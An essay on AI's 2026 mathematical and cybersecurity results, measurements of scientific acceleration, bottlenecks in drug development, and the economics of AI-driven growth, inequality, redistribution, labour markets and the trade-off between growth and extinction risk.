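On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had obtained from Anthropic's models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. A short formula estimates how many primes lie below a number n, and under the hypothesis the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of n.

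AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis by October. There are about 2 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The weaker version limits the formula's error in estimating that count to roughly 10²¹, and the full hypothesis limits it to roughly 10¹².

The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody could read that much, but volunteers verified it in a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is in Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

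Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. There are fast methods for the determinant, but Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Mathematicians had long treated the problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

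AI now also solves open problems in bulk. On 6 October OpenAI released a batch of results, and ChatGPT Pro spent an average of about three hours thinking on each, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results from about 4,000 attempted problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases.

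Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost per result to about 11 times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000. Many mathematicians earn at least that much in a month or two.

Lean certificates covered 42% of the 372 proofs in the batch. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. Aaronson noted in November that mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked Lean certificates, but none that had them. So fast checking saves time and also lets people rely on results they haven't yet understood.

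### From a theorem to a technology

Few of these results change what anyone can build. In early November, AI proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. The proof rules out a type of speed-up that most experts already thought impossible, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that it doesn't affect how people build quantum computers.

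The same is true of much of the year's mathematics. Number theorists had worked out many consequences of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it, and Aaronson thinks the weaker version already implied most of them. VP ≠ VNP means that no fast method exists, so people can stop looking for one, but the result gives them nothing new to use.

New algorithms can feed into technology more directly, though the practical gain can be tiny. On the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. They credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The old method's running time grew in proportion to the size of the network multiplied by a second factor, which the new method removes. This solves a problem that had been open for decades, but the factor is at most about 4 for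 any network that could physically exist, so the new method may not make any real program faster.

These results may still matter eventually. Number theory had few practical uses until the 1970s, when cryptographers began to base encryption on it. But with a similar delay, most of the benefit would come well after the period when an intelligence explosion is supposed to happen.

People also have to understand a result before they can build on it themselves. OpenAI's October batch included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent much of her career on the problem, says the paper is impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will probably take years to understand the Riemann proof. AI could shorten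 this delay too. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model for two of the paper's key claims, it assembled them from statements scattered throughout the text.

### Counting discoveries

In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR tried to measure whether whole fields are moving faster, which famous results don't show. Its staff had AI agents collect records of discoveries in several fields, audited the results, and looked for a change in pace around January 2026. They found a sharp acceleration in cybersecurity, a likely one in mathematics, and none in the efficiency of algorithms.

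The table shows how many security flaws developers disclosed in four kinds of widely used software. cURL transfers data between computers, and OpenSSL encrypts internet traffic. The fourth column assumes that the 2026 pace continues for the whole year.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | 2026 pace compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
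| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The rise includes more serious flaws. cURL's developers rated two flaws as more than "low" severity in 2025, but 14 in less than half of 2026. Only three of those 14 are credited to AI, so people may have found the other 11 by other means, or used AI without mentioning it.

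Spending on the search for flaws has also increased. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of free model use for finding and fixing them. Ten times as much searching should turn up more flaws, even with the same tools.

So far, attacks haven't risen as much as discoveries of flaws. The security company VulnCheck reported that the number of disclosed flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited grew by 10%. Attacks often come to light months after the flaws they exploit, so the gap may narrow.

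METR looked at lists of open math problems drawn up before AI could solve any of them. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100, of which people solved just under two a year from 2019 to 2025. Three more results followed in the first seven and a half months of 2026, two of them with AI. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry showed no acceleration, and its most recent solution came in 2024. METR called this weak evidence of a speed-up.

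The evidence is much stronger now. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and by August 2026 mathematicians had solved one of them. AI then solved two in about three months. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that, before the Riemann proof, an OpenAI model had shown that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Seven problems are too few to give a reliable rate, but two solutions in three months after one in 26 years are hard to attribute to luck.

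Counts of papers are less useful. Mathematicians posted 377 papers on combinatorics to the preprint server arXiv in January 2026 and 743 in July. However, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found in June that papers didn't contain more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that published theorems had no fewer errors than in 2022. Each author's output had risen, but mostly because papers had more coauthors. For example, if five people write five papers among themselves, going from two authors per paper to three means each person appears on three papers instead of two, on average, even though the number of papers hasn't changed.

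80,000 Hours cites a more optimistic finding that scientists who used AI produced about 30% more papers in 2024 than similar scientists who didn't. Some of the extra papers could come from AI users joining more teams. But the quality of their papers was, if anything, slightly higher, so the gain may still be partly real.

### Easy checking is not enough

METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running records of algorithmic progress. This third finding is the most surprising, because anyone can measure whether a program runs faster, so algorithms should suit AI about as well as mathematics does.

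Stockfish, a chess program, has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers credit a language model with one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems such as delivery schedules, gained a total of 40% in speed over four yearly releases, but only 0.6% in the latest. AI set a record for training a small image-recognition model, cutting the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before. In the NanoGPT competition, the five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of the total progress.

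METR suggests several explanations. People may be spending far less on using AI to improve these programs than on finding security flaws. Models may be worse at this kind of problem, or the records may be too patchy to show a change. AI companies may also keep their best discoveries secret. That last explanation is plausible for methods of training AI, since Anthropic has deliberately limited how much its public model Fable 5 helps with building leading AI systems, but it doesn't explain why there has been so little change in chess programs and delivery planning.

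Alternatively, people may have already found most of the large gains in these programs. Mathematicians have a huge number of unsolved problems, so an AI system that fails at one can try another. Stockfish's developers have only one program to improve, and they have worked on it for over a decade.

A better algorithm can also have only a small effect on the whole system. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AI system AlphaEvolve had made an important piece of code for training its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. These figures imply that the code took up only about 5% of the training time, so even making it run instantly would have shortened training by only about 5%.

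METR's study also has a selection problem, which it partly acknowledges. The fields where progress can be measured with a single number are mostly those where results are easy to check. Physicists, chemists and biologists usually judge one another's work by its quality, so they have no equivalent record that would show a speed-up. AI could be speeding up chemistry without anyone being able to show it, but it is more likely that fields where results are harder to check have gained less, because it is harder to train models on them.

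### Research in the physical world

The optimistic case for other sciences is that AI could add many more researchers. 80,000 Hours counts about 10 million scientists in the world. If companies could run hundreds of millions of AI systems as productive as human scientists, research labour would grow about a hundredfold. Forethought estimates that this could bring 100 years of technological progress in under ten years. 80,000 Hours expects mathematics and philosophy to advance fastest, because all the work can be done on computers. It thinks digital scientists in other fields would soon be held back because they can't handle physical objects.

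The CES formula used for compute bottlenecks gives a sense of how much this matters. Here, laboratories replace chips, laboratories and researchers have equal weight, and the number of laboratories stays fixed.

| How well thinking replaces experiments | ρ | Pace with 100 times the researchers | Time for 100 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly well | 0 | 10 times | 10 years |
| Poorly | −0.4 | 3.9 times | 26 years |
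| Very poorly | −1 | 2 times | 50 years |

Forethought's estimate therefore holds only if thinking can replace experiments at least fairly well, or if the number of laboratories grows greatly. Nobody has measured ρ for biology or materials science, and it surely differs between them. Robots that ran experiments would also change the calculation, because the number of laboratories would no longer be fixed.

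### A drug from target to approval

Medicine shows how little faster thinking can achieve by itself. Researchers first look for a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. They design a molecule that acts on it, test the molecule in cells and animals, and then give it to people in three phases of trials. The first phase mainly tests safety, the second looks for signs that the drug works, and the third compares it with existing treatment or a placebo in many patients. Regulators then review the results.

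The durations below are invented but show the general pattern. "Desk work" means all work that could be done on a computer, such as analysing data, designing molecules and writing applications.

| Stage | Years | Of which desk work | Years if desk work is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Designing a molecule | 3 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Animal tests | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Human trials | 6 | 1 | 5.1 |
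| Regulators' review | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Total | 13 | 4.5 | 8.95 |

Drug design becomes more than twice as fast, but the whole process only about 1.5 times as fast. Doing the desk work instantly would save less than six more months.

AI could help more by choosing better drugs than by choosing them sooner. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new medicines, even if each medicine took as long to develop as it does now. Companies could also test more drugs at once, though they would need more patients, hospitals and money.

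Progress is harder to speed up when each step depends on the last. If researchers need the results of one drug's trials before they can design a better drug, they can complete at most about one round every nine years in this example. The shortest possible feedback loop in medicine is therefore much longer than in software.

This is the main difficulty for the claim in Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress decades of progress in biology into five to ten years. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that cells and animals grow at their own speed, that good data is often scarce, and that trials and regulation take time. But he expects large numbers of very capable AI systems to get around much of this by inventing better tools for measuring and altering living things and by running many experiments at once.

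He also argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. The statistics partly support him, since researchers need only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. But a larger effect doesn't help with finding rare side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people. And using a more intelligent AI to design the drug doesn't shorten the wait for a harm that appears only after five years.

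A detailed enough simulation of the human body could remove some of the waiting. But before trusting it, researchers would have to compare its predictions with results in real patients, which means running slow trials. Amodei's claim is more believable for laboratory discoveries than for treatments available to patients within the same decade.

### Technical delays and slow adoption

Some of these delays would remain even if everyone involved wanted to move as fast as possible, such as those caused by a trial that follows patients for five years or by the lack of capable robots. Better technology may eventually shorten them.

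Other delays come during adoption, such as when an application waits in a regulator's queue. These delays can shrink quickly when people agree that the matter is urgent. But if a regulator suddenly receives ten times as many applications, its queue will grow unless it hires staff or lets AI do some of the review.

The two kinds of delay vary by field. Other mathematicians can use a proof at once, so adoption adds almost no delay. Security flaws are easy to find on a computer, but a fix protects only the people who install it, so adoption causes most of the delay. Both kinds of delay slow new medicines, one after the other.

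### The wider economy

In a 2026 survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on their companies so far. The remaining tenth could still have made large gains, but if those companies were of average size and had become 10% more productive, productivity across all the companies would have risen by only 1%. We also can't tell from the survey how much of the delay is technical, because executives would report no effect whether the tools worked poorly or their staff had hardly used them.

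Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from barely noticeable to extreme. 80,000 Hours reproduces a chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in which income per person in the United States grows by 1.9% a year on its old trend and by 2.1% a year for ten years with help from AI. After those ten years, people would be about 2% richer than on the old trend. The chart also shows a scenario in which growth explodes and another in which humanity dies out. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey forecast growth much closer to 2.1% than to an explosion, even when they assumed extremely rapid AI progress.

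National statistics would be slow to show a modest effect. Suppose growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. Economists would then need about 100 years of data to be reasonably sure of an extra 0.2 points a year, about four years for an extra point, and about one year for two extra points. Flat productivity figures are therefore good evidence that no explosion is under way, but weak evidence about whether AI has begun to help.

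The economist William Nordhaus proposed broader tests of whether computers were about to set off explosive growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If they were, for example, productivity growth should already be rising and capital should be earning a growing share of income. Nordhaus concluded that an explosion was not near. His data ended before AI agents arrived, so the tests are worth repeating, but they would detect a change only after it had spread through much of the economy.

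Records from individual fields would give an earlier warning. Drug companies could publish yearly figures on how many AI-designed drugs entered each trial phase and what share advanced to the next. A higher success rate in phase two would be the most informative sign, because that is when researchers first learn whether their ideas about a disease were right. In cybersecurity, the time from finding a flaw to most users installing the fix would show whether adoption is keeping up with discovery.

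For physical technology, METR points to a Santa Fe Institute database that tracks the unit costs of 66 technologies. Most such costs have fallen at a fairly steady rate for long periods, which makes a change in pace easier to see. The records end in 2013, so they can serve only as a baseline until someone extends them. Researchers could then compare industries that use AI heavily in their research with those that hardly use it. If costs began to fall faster only in the industries that use AI heavily, that would be much better evidence that AI is speeding up technology than another proof of a famous theorem.

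## What faster progress would do to average quality of life

Drugs, machines and software can improve faster without most people living better. Whether faster progress raises the average quality of life depends on how we define quality of life and how widely people share the gains.

### Income, welfare and satisfaction

Income per person is the usual measure of average quality of life, partly because governments publish it regularly. It is correlated with many things people want, such as better housing and medical care, but it leaves out free time, unpaid work and length of life. A dollar also counts the same whether it goes to a billionaire or a cleaner.

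The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow proposed a broader measure in *Beyond GDP?* (2016). Suppose you will live as a random person in France, without knowing how rich you will be or how long you will live. A country's score is the share of American consumption that would make a random life in the United States equally attractive. In simplified form, the comparison is:

log(score) = (extra length of life, as a share) × (value of a year of life) + difference in log consumption + difference in the value of leisure − ½ × difference in inequality

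Income per person in France was about 67% of the American level, but France scored about 92% of the American level on a broader welfare measure, because its people lived longer, worked less and had more equal incomes. The measure expresses the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and it defines inequality as the variance of log consumption. Across all the countries, differences in death rates mattered most.

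The measure works better when change is slow. Jones and Klenow explain in an appendix that it uses leisure and death rates from a single year and assumes they stay the same. During an AI boom, a country's score could therefore miss most of the changes its people were about to experience.

Surveys of life satisfaction ask people to rate their own lives, often from 0 to 10, so researchers don't have to choose what matters. Using data from more than 100 countries, Angus Deaton found in 2008 that each doubling of national income went along with about the same rise in satisfaction. But Richard Easterlin observed in 1974 that average happiness in the United States had hardly changed since the 1940s, although incomes had risen a lot. Economists still argue about whether this holds elsewhere. If people judge their income partly by comparing it with their neighbours', a raise will please them less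 when everyone else gets one too.

### What another doubling is worth

Small differences in growth rates lead to large differences in income. After 20 years, income is about 1.5 times as high at 2% annual growth, 2.7 times at 5% and 6.7 times at 10%. The gains in welfare differ much less, because people spend extra money first on what they need most.

The table converts these incomes into extra years of life for someone who lives to 80, using Jones's estimate that Americans value a year of life at about six years' consumption. Each entry is the number of extra years at today's income that would be worth as much as living all 80 years at the higher income.

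| Yearly growth for 20 years | Income | If each doubling adds as much as the last | If each doubling adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 times | 5 years | 4 years |
| 5% | 2.7 times | 13 years | 8 years |
| 10% | 6.7 times | 25 years | 11 years |
| Unlimited income | no limit | no limit | 13 years |

Deaton's survey results fit the third column better, but many economists use something closer to the fourth when they study how people deal with risk. In the fourth column, raising growth from 5% to 10% is worth about three extra years of life, and even infinite income is worth only 13 years.

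Longer life doesn't lose value the way extra income does. Someone who lives to 88 instead of 80 gets 10% more of everything they enjoy, and the richer they are, the more each extra year is worth to them. A medical breakthrough could therefore improve lives more than another doubling of income, though slow human trials may mean the income comes first.

### Past inventions and today's chatbots

The main reason for hope is that technology has raised living standards before. American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, and worldwide life expectancy has risen from about 32 years in 1900 to more than 70 now. Governments, unions and public health campaigns all contributed, but they couldn't have achieved these gains without new technology.

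William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only around 3% of the total value of major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Competitors copied the inventions and prices fell, so most of the value went to customers. If AI follows this pattern, its makers could become extremely rich, and everyone else combined could still gain far more.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure what AI users gain. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all chatbots for a month for a payment. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount shows how much people value access.

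The average value per user came to $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, that is $172 billion a year, or roughly half a per cent of American GDP. By comparison, forecasters expected consumers worldwide to spend about $14 billion on these tools in 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the estimate, put the total at $183 billion in July 2026. All of the growth since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly.

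The typical user gets much less value from chatbots than the average suggests. Half of all users would give them up for about $11 a month. If every user valued them at that amount, the total value would be about $16 billion. The average depends heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. It may understate how much they gain, because the calculation counts no value above $500 and 12% of users refused to give up chatbots for that much.

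These are answers to a hypothetical question, and they leave out effects on other people. Someone may refuse to give up a chatbot mainly because their colleagues have one. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found this problem with social media. American students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for a month while others stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave it. Nobody seems to have run the same test for chatbots.

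AI may also save people time at home. Augmented Returns' *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* reports that ChatGPT users spend more time browsing for leisure, possibly because they finish chores faster. That gain would not be included in GDP, but it would count as leisure in Jones and Klenow's measure.

### Twice the output for the same wages

Average income can double while most people gain nothing. Suppose an economy's output doubles from 100 to 200, but labour's share of income, the part people earn by working, falls from 60% to 30%. Total wages stay at 60, and all of the extra income goes to the owners of machines, buildings, companies and other capital.

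The table shows what this would mean for households that earn the same wage but own different amounts.

| Household's capital | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| A tenth of the average | $64,000 | $74,000 |
| The average | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Five times the average | $260,000 | $760,000 |

Few households own as much as the average, because a small minority owns most of the wealth.

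Total wages can rise even if labour's share of output falls. If output grew 10% a year for 20 years, it would be 6.7 times as large, and total wages would more than triple even if labour's share halved. With 5% growth they would rise by about a third, and with 2% growth they would fall by about a quarter. Workers therefore have the most to fear if AI takes over their jobs but adds little to total output.

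Wages in industrial Britain lagged far behind output for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages therefore grew by about 0.2% a year for 60 years, longer than most people's working lives. Other historians find somewhat faster wage growth, but few think wages kept up with output. Between 1840 and 1900, wages grew faster than output, with real wages rising by 123% and output per worker by 90%.

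On Allen's account, industrialists eventually built up enough capital to make labour scarce, so employers had to raise wages. People who expect AI to raise wages in the long run often cite this recovery, but it depended on machines needing workers.

### Who would own the machines

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that this kind of recovery may not happen again. Until now, building more machines has raised wages and lowered the return on capital, since a third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands. If robots can use the hammers, extra capital stays useful and its owners receive almost all income.

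Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American income before taxes and benefits, and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. But the assets most likely to gain from AI are company shares, whose ownership has a Gini coefficient above 0.9, and stakes in private start-ups, which even fewer people own. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income could reach about 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

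Other writers expect existing wealth to cushion the change. 80,000 Hours says that more than half of Americans are worth over $100,000 and would quickly become multimillionaires in an AI boom. It also expects wages to rise at first, as people move into tasks that AI can't yet do. However, the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel doubt that automation would raise the value of an ordinary house in Kansas City much. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

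The prospects for poor countries matter even more for the world average. For about 75 years these countries have grown faster on average than rich ones, by combining imported machines with plentiful labour. If labour loses its value, they lose this route to growth. Natural resources would help some of them, but these earn only about 5% of world income and often belong to foreigners.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that labour's share of income could fall a long way but thinks zero is an extreme case. For it to reach zero, machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people at everything, or capital would have to keep earning enough to attract new investment however much of it there was. AI progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes old machines obsolete. If investors want 5% a year, a $100,000 robot has to earn $15,000 in a year when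 it loses a tenth of its value, and $55,000 in a year when it loses half. Capital's share might therefore settle at 60% or 80% of income.

This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share will fall to zero, but people who live on wages could still lose income. If capital's share doubled from 40% to 80%, labour's share would fall from 60% to 20%, and total wages would fall unless output at least tripled.

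In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz questions other assumptions behind the argument that inequality would grow without limit. Governments would have to respect property claims of any size forever and redistribute little, and people would have to stay in control of their investments in a world of far more capable AI. If those assumptions fail, today's shareholders may not own everything, but ordinary people wouldn't necessarily be better off.

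### Sharing the gains

A rich automated economy could afford to redistribute income. In the household example, a 30% tax on capital income would fund a payment of $42,000 a year to every household after the change, if the tax didn't reduce investment. A household with no capital would then have $102,000 a year.

Trammell and Patel favour steep taxes on large fortunes, and especially on large inheritances. They admit that such taxes would discourage saving, and that this would slow growth more than it does today if growth depended mainly on building machines. Capital could also move abroad faster. If two countries start with equal amounts and one raises its tax, investors can put all their new money into the other. The second country would then have twice as much capital as the first after about a decade if the return is 5%, but in less than a year if it is 100%. A tax on capital might therefore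 work only if almost every country took part.

Albrecht argues that taxing capital would hurt workers during the transition, while people and machines still work together. A tax that leads to fewer machines makes each worker less productive, which lowers wages. Payments to households could offset the loss, so the net effect depends on how strongly investors react and how the government uses the revenue.

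In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose shifting the tax burden from wages to consumption and avoiding taxes on investment for as long as possible. A government would tax AI services people buy for their own use, but not AI systems companies use in production. If AI systems later own resources and use them for their own growth, taxing people's consumption may raise too little revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting, because taking a lot now leaves less to grow. The best tax rate therefore depends on how much people care about the future.

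A basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would need a lot of revenue. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) calculates that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation for its profits to fund payments worth 11% of GDP, assuming that no new jobs appeared. If the government's share of those profits rose from 15% to about 33%, the required productivity would fall by about half. But 11% of American GDP is roughly $10,000 a person, which is below the official poverty line for someone living alone. The economist Daniel Waldenström also warns that very progressive taxes and basic income could weaken the incentive to work and slow growth. This would be a serious problem while the economy still needs most people's work, but would matter much less if it no longer does.

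Wider ownership would depend less than benefits do on yearly political decisions. Governments could give every child a stake in a public investment fund, or make it easier for small savers to invest in private companies. In the United States, private companies' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, so ordinary savers miss more of the growth. Building up public funds would cost governments less before AI companies become much more valuable.

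### Evidence from jobs, prices and schools

The clearest sign of harm to workers is among young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay barely changed. Employment fell mainly where people used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

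In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time, but the researchers ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 1%.

Both results may be right, because an employer can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay, and the affected group is too small to move a national average much. If young people in exposed occupations made up 2% of all workers, a 16% fall in their employment would lower total employment by only 0.3%. Both studies predate the much more capable agents of 2026.

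AI can also help beginners once they have a job. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant made customer support staff 15% more productive on average, with the largest gains among the least experienced. A company can respond by training beginners faster or by hiring fewer of them. If it hires fewer, it may run short of experienced staff a few years later.

Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had previously seen no effect of AI in American productivity statistics, but in March 2026 took a large upward revision as a sign of one. Higher productivity makes higher wages possible, but workers may wait a long time for them, as they did in early industrial Britain.

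Lower prices could help people whose wages don't rise. AI has made some services, such as translation, almost free, but the benefit depends on how much people used to spend on them. If a household spends 5% of its money on things that AI makes free and a third on rent, a 15% rise in rent would cancel the gain.

Data centres can also push prices up. The independent monitor of PJM, the electricity market that covers 13 eastern and midwestern states, estimated in 2025 that data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for one year, or about $140 for every person the market serves. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in the same year that prices had tended to rise less in states where electricity demand grew faster, because more customers shared the grid's fixed costs. New demand probably lowers bills where there is spare capacity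 and raises them where there isn't.

Experiments in education have also had opposite results. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different tools for practising maths. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but did 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Greg Kestin and colleagues found in 2025 that physics students at Harvard learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and in less time. How people use AI evidently matters a lot, and students in a hurry will often choose a chatbot that gives them the answer.

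### Work, skill and a say in decisions

Income can't replace everything people get from work. After the only large factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, researchers led by Marie Jahoda and Paul Lazarsfeld found that the unemployed did less with their free time than expected, giving up activities they could still afford. Loans from the village library fell by about half, even though it had stopped charging for them.

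But those villagers were poor and had lost their place in a society that expected them to work. That expectation seems to matter a great deal. In a 2014 study, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although their days hardly changed. Life without paid work may therefore be much better when it is normal than when it feels like failure, but nobody has seen a whole society quickly make it normal.

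People can also lose skills they still need. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors in Polish clinics who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before they had AI. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall. If AI works reliably, patients may still gain overall, but they would be worse off than before whenever it failed.

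People could also lose their influence over how society works. Governments need workers to run the economy and pay taxes, and soldiers to defend the country, which gives ordinary people some power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this power could fade as AI replaces people, even if no AI system ever rebels. Trammell and Patel think a democracy could survive the change, but only if people design institutions that keep power widely spread. State payments are less secure if recipients can't vote out a government that stops paying.

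None of these losses would lower GDP, and some might not appear in surveys of life satisfaction, because people can get used to having less control. Researchers would have to measure them separately, for example by testing how well professionals work when AI is unavailable.

### How much risk growth is worth

The greatest possible loss is human extinction, an existential risk that many AI researchers take seriously. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

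Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much of this risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In the first version of the model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. Society should continue as long as:

value of a year of life < g / δ

The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, starts at about 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, which is above 6, so it makes sense to start. People value their lives more as they get richer, so the best choice is to stop when the value reaches 10. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't start.

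The best time to stop running AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds as much welfare as the last, society should run AI for 40 years. Consumption then rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If each doubling adds half as much as the last, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%.

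A second version has a single decision, with all the risk at the start. Society compares welfare without AI to welfare with AI multiplied by the chance of surviving. When each doubling adds half as much as the last, welfare is:

W = 7/d − 1/(d + g)

The 7 is the welfare from a year with infinite income, on a scale where a year at today's income is worth 6. The discount rate d is how much less each year counts than the year before. It includes the yearly death rate, because people may not live to enjoy later gains. With d at 2%, W is 325 with ordinary growth of 2% and 341.7 with 10% growth. Society should therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

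If AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, d falls to 1.5%, W rises to 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. The table gives Jones's results for different assumptions.

| Welfare from extra income | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds about as much as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
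| Each doubling adds half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| Each doubling adds a quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite income justifies little extra risk, because people already have most of the welfare that money can bring. Longer life justifies far more risk, because people are trading one risk of death for another. The researchers' median risk estimate of 5% would be slightly too high to accept for income alone, but well below the limit if AI also halved the death rate.

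That assumption about medicine is very optimistic, because it implies an average lifespan of 200 years. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people consider extinction much worse because it also prevents future generations from existing, so they would accept less risk.

When Jones gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk falls if AI only raises incomes, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate. Much of that increase comes from counting total welfare in a population that keeps growing because fewer people die. Someone who cares about average quality of life wouldn't count a larger population as a benefit in itself.

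People would disagree about the gamble even if they agreed on the odds. Suppose each doubling of consumption adds half as much to well-being as the last. Someone with half the average American consumption then values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, while someone with twice the average values it at 13. If g/δ is 10, the poorer person should want to go ahead and the richer one should refuse. They can't choose separately, because extinction would affect both.

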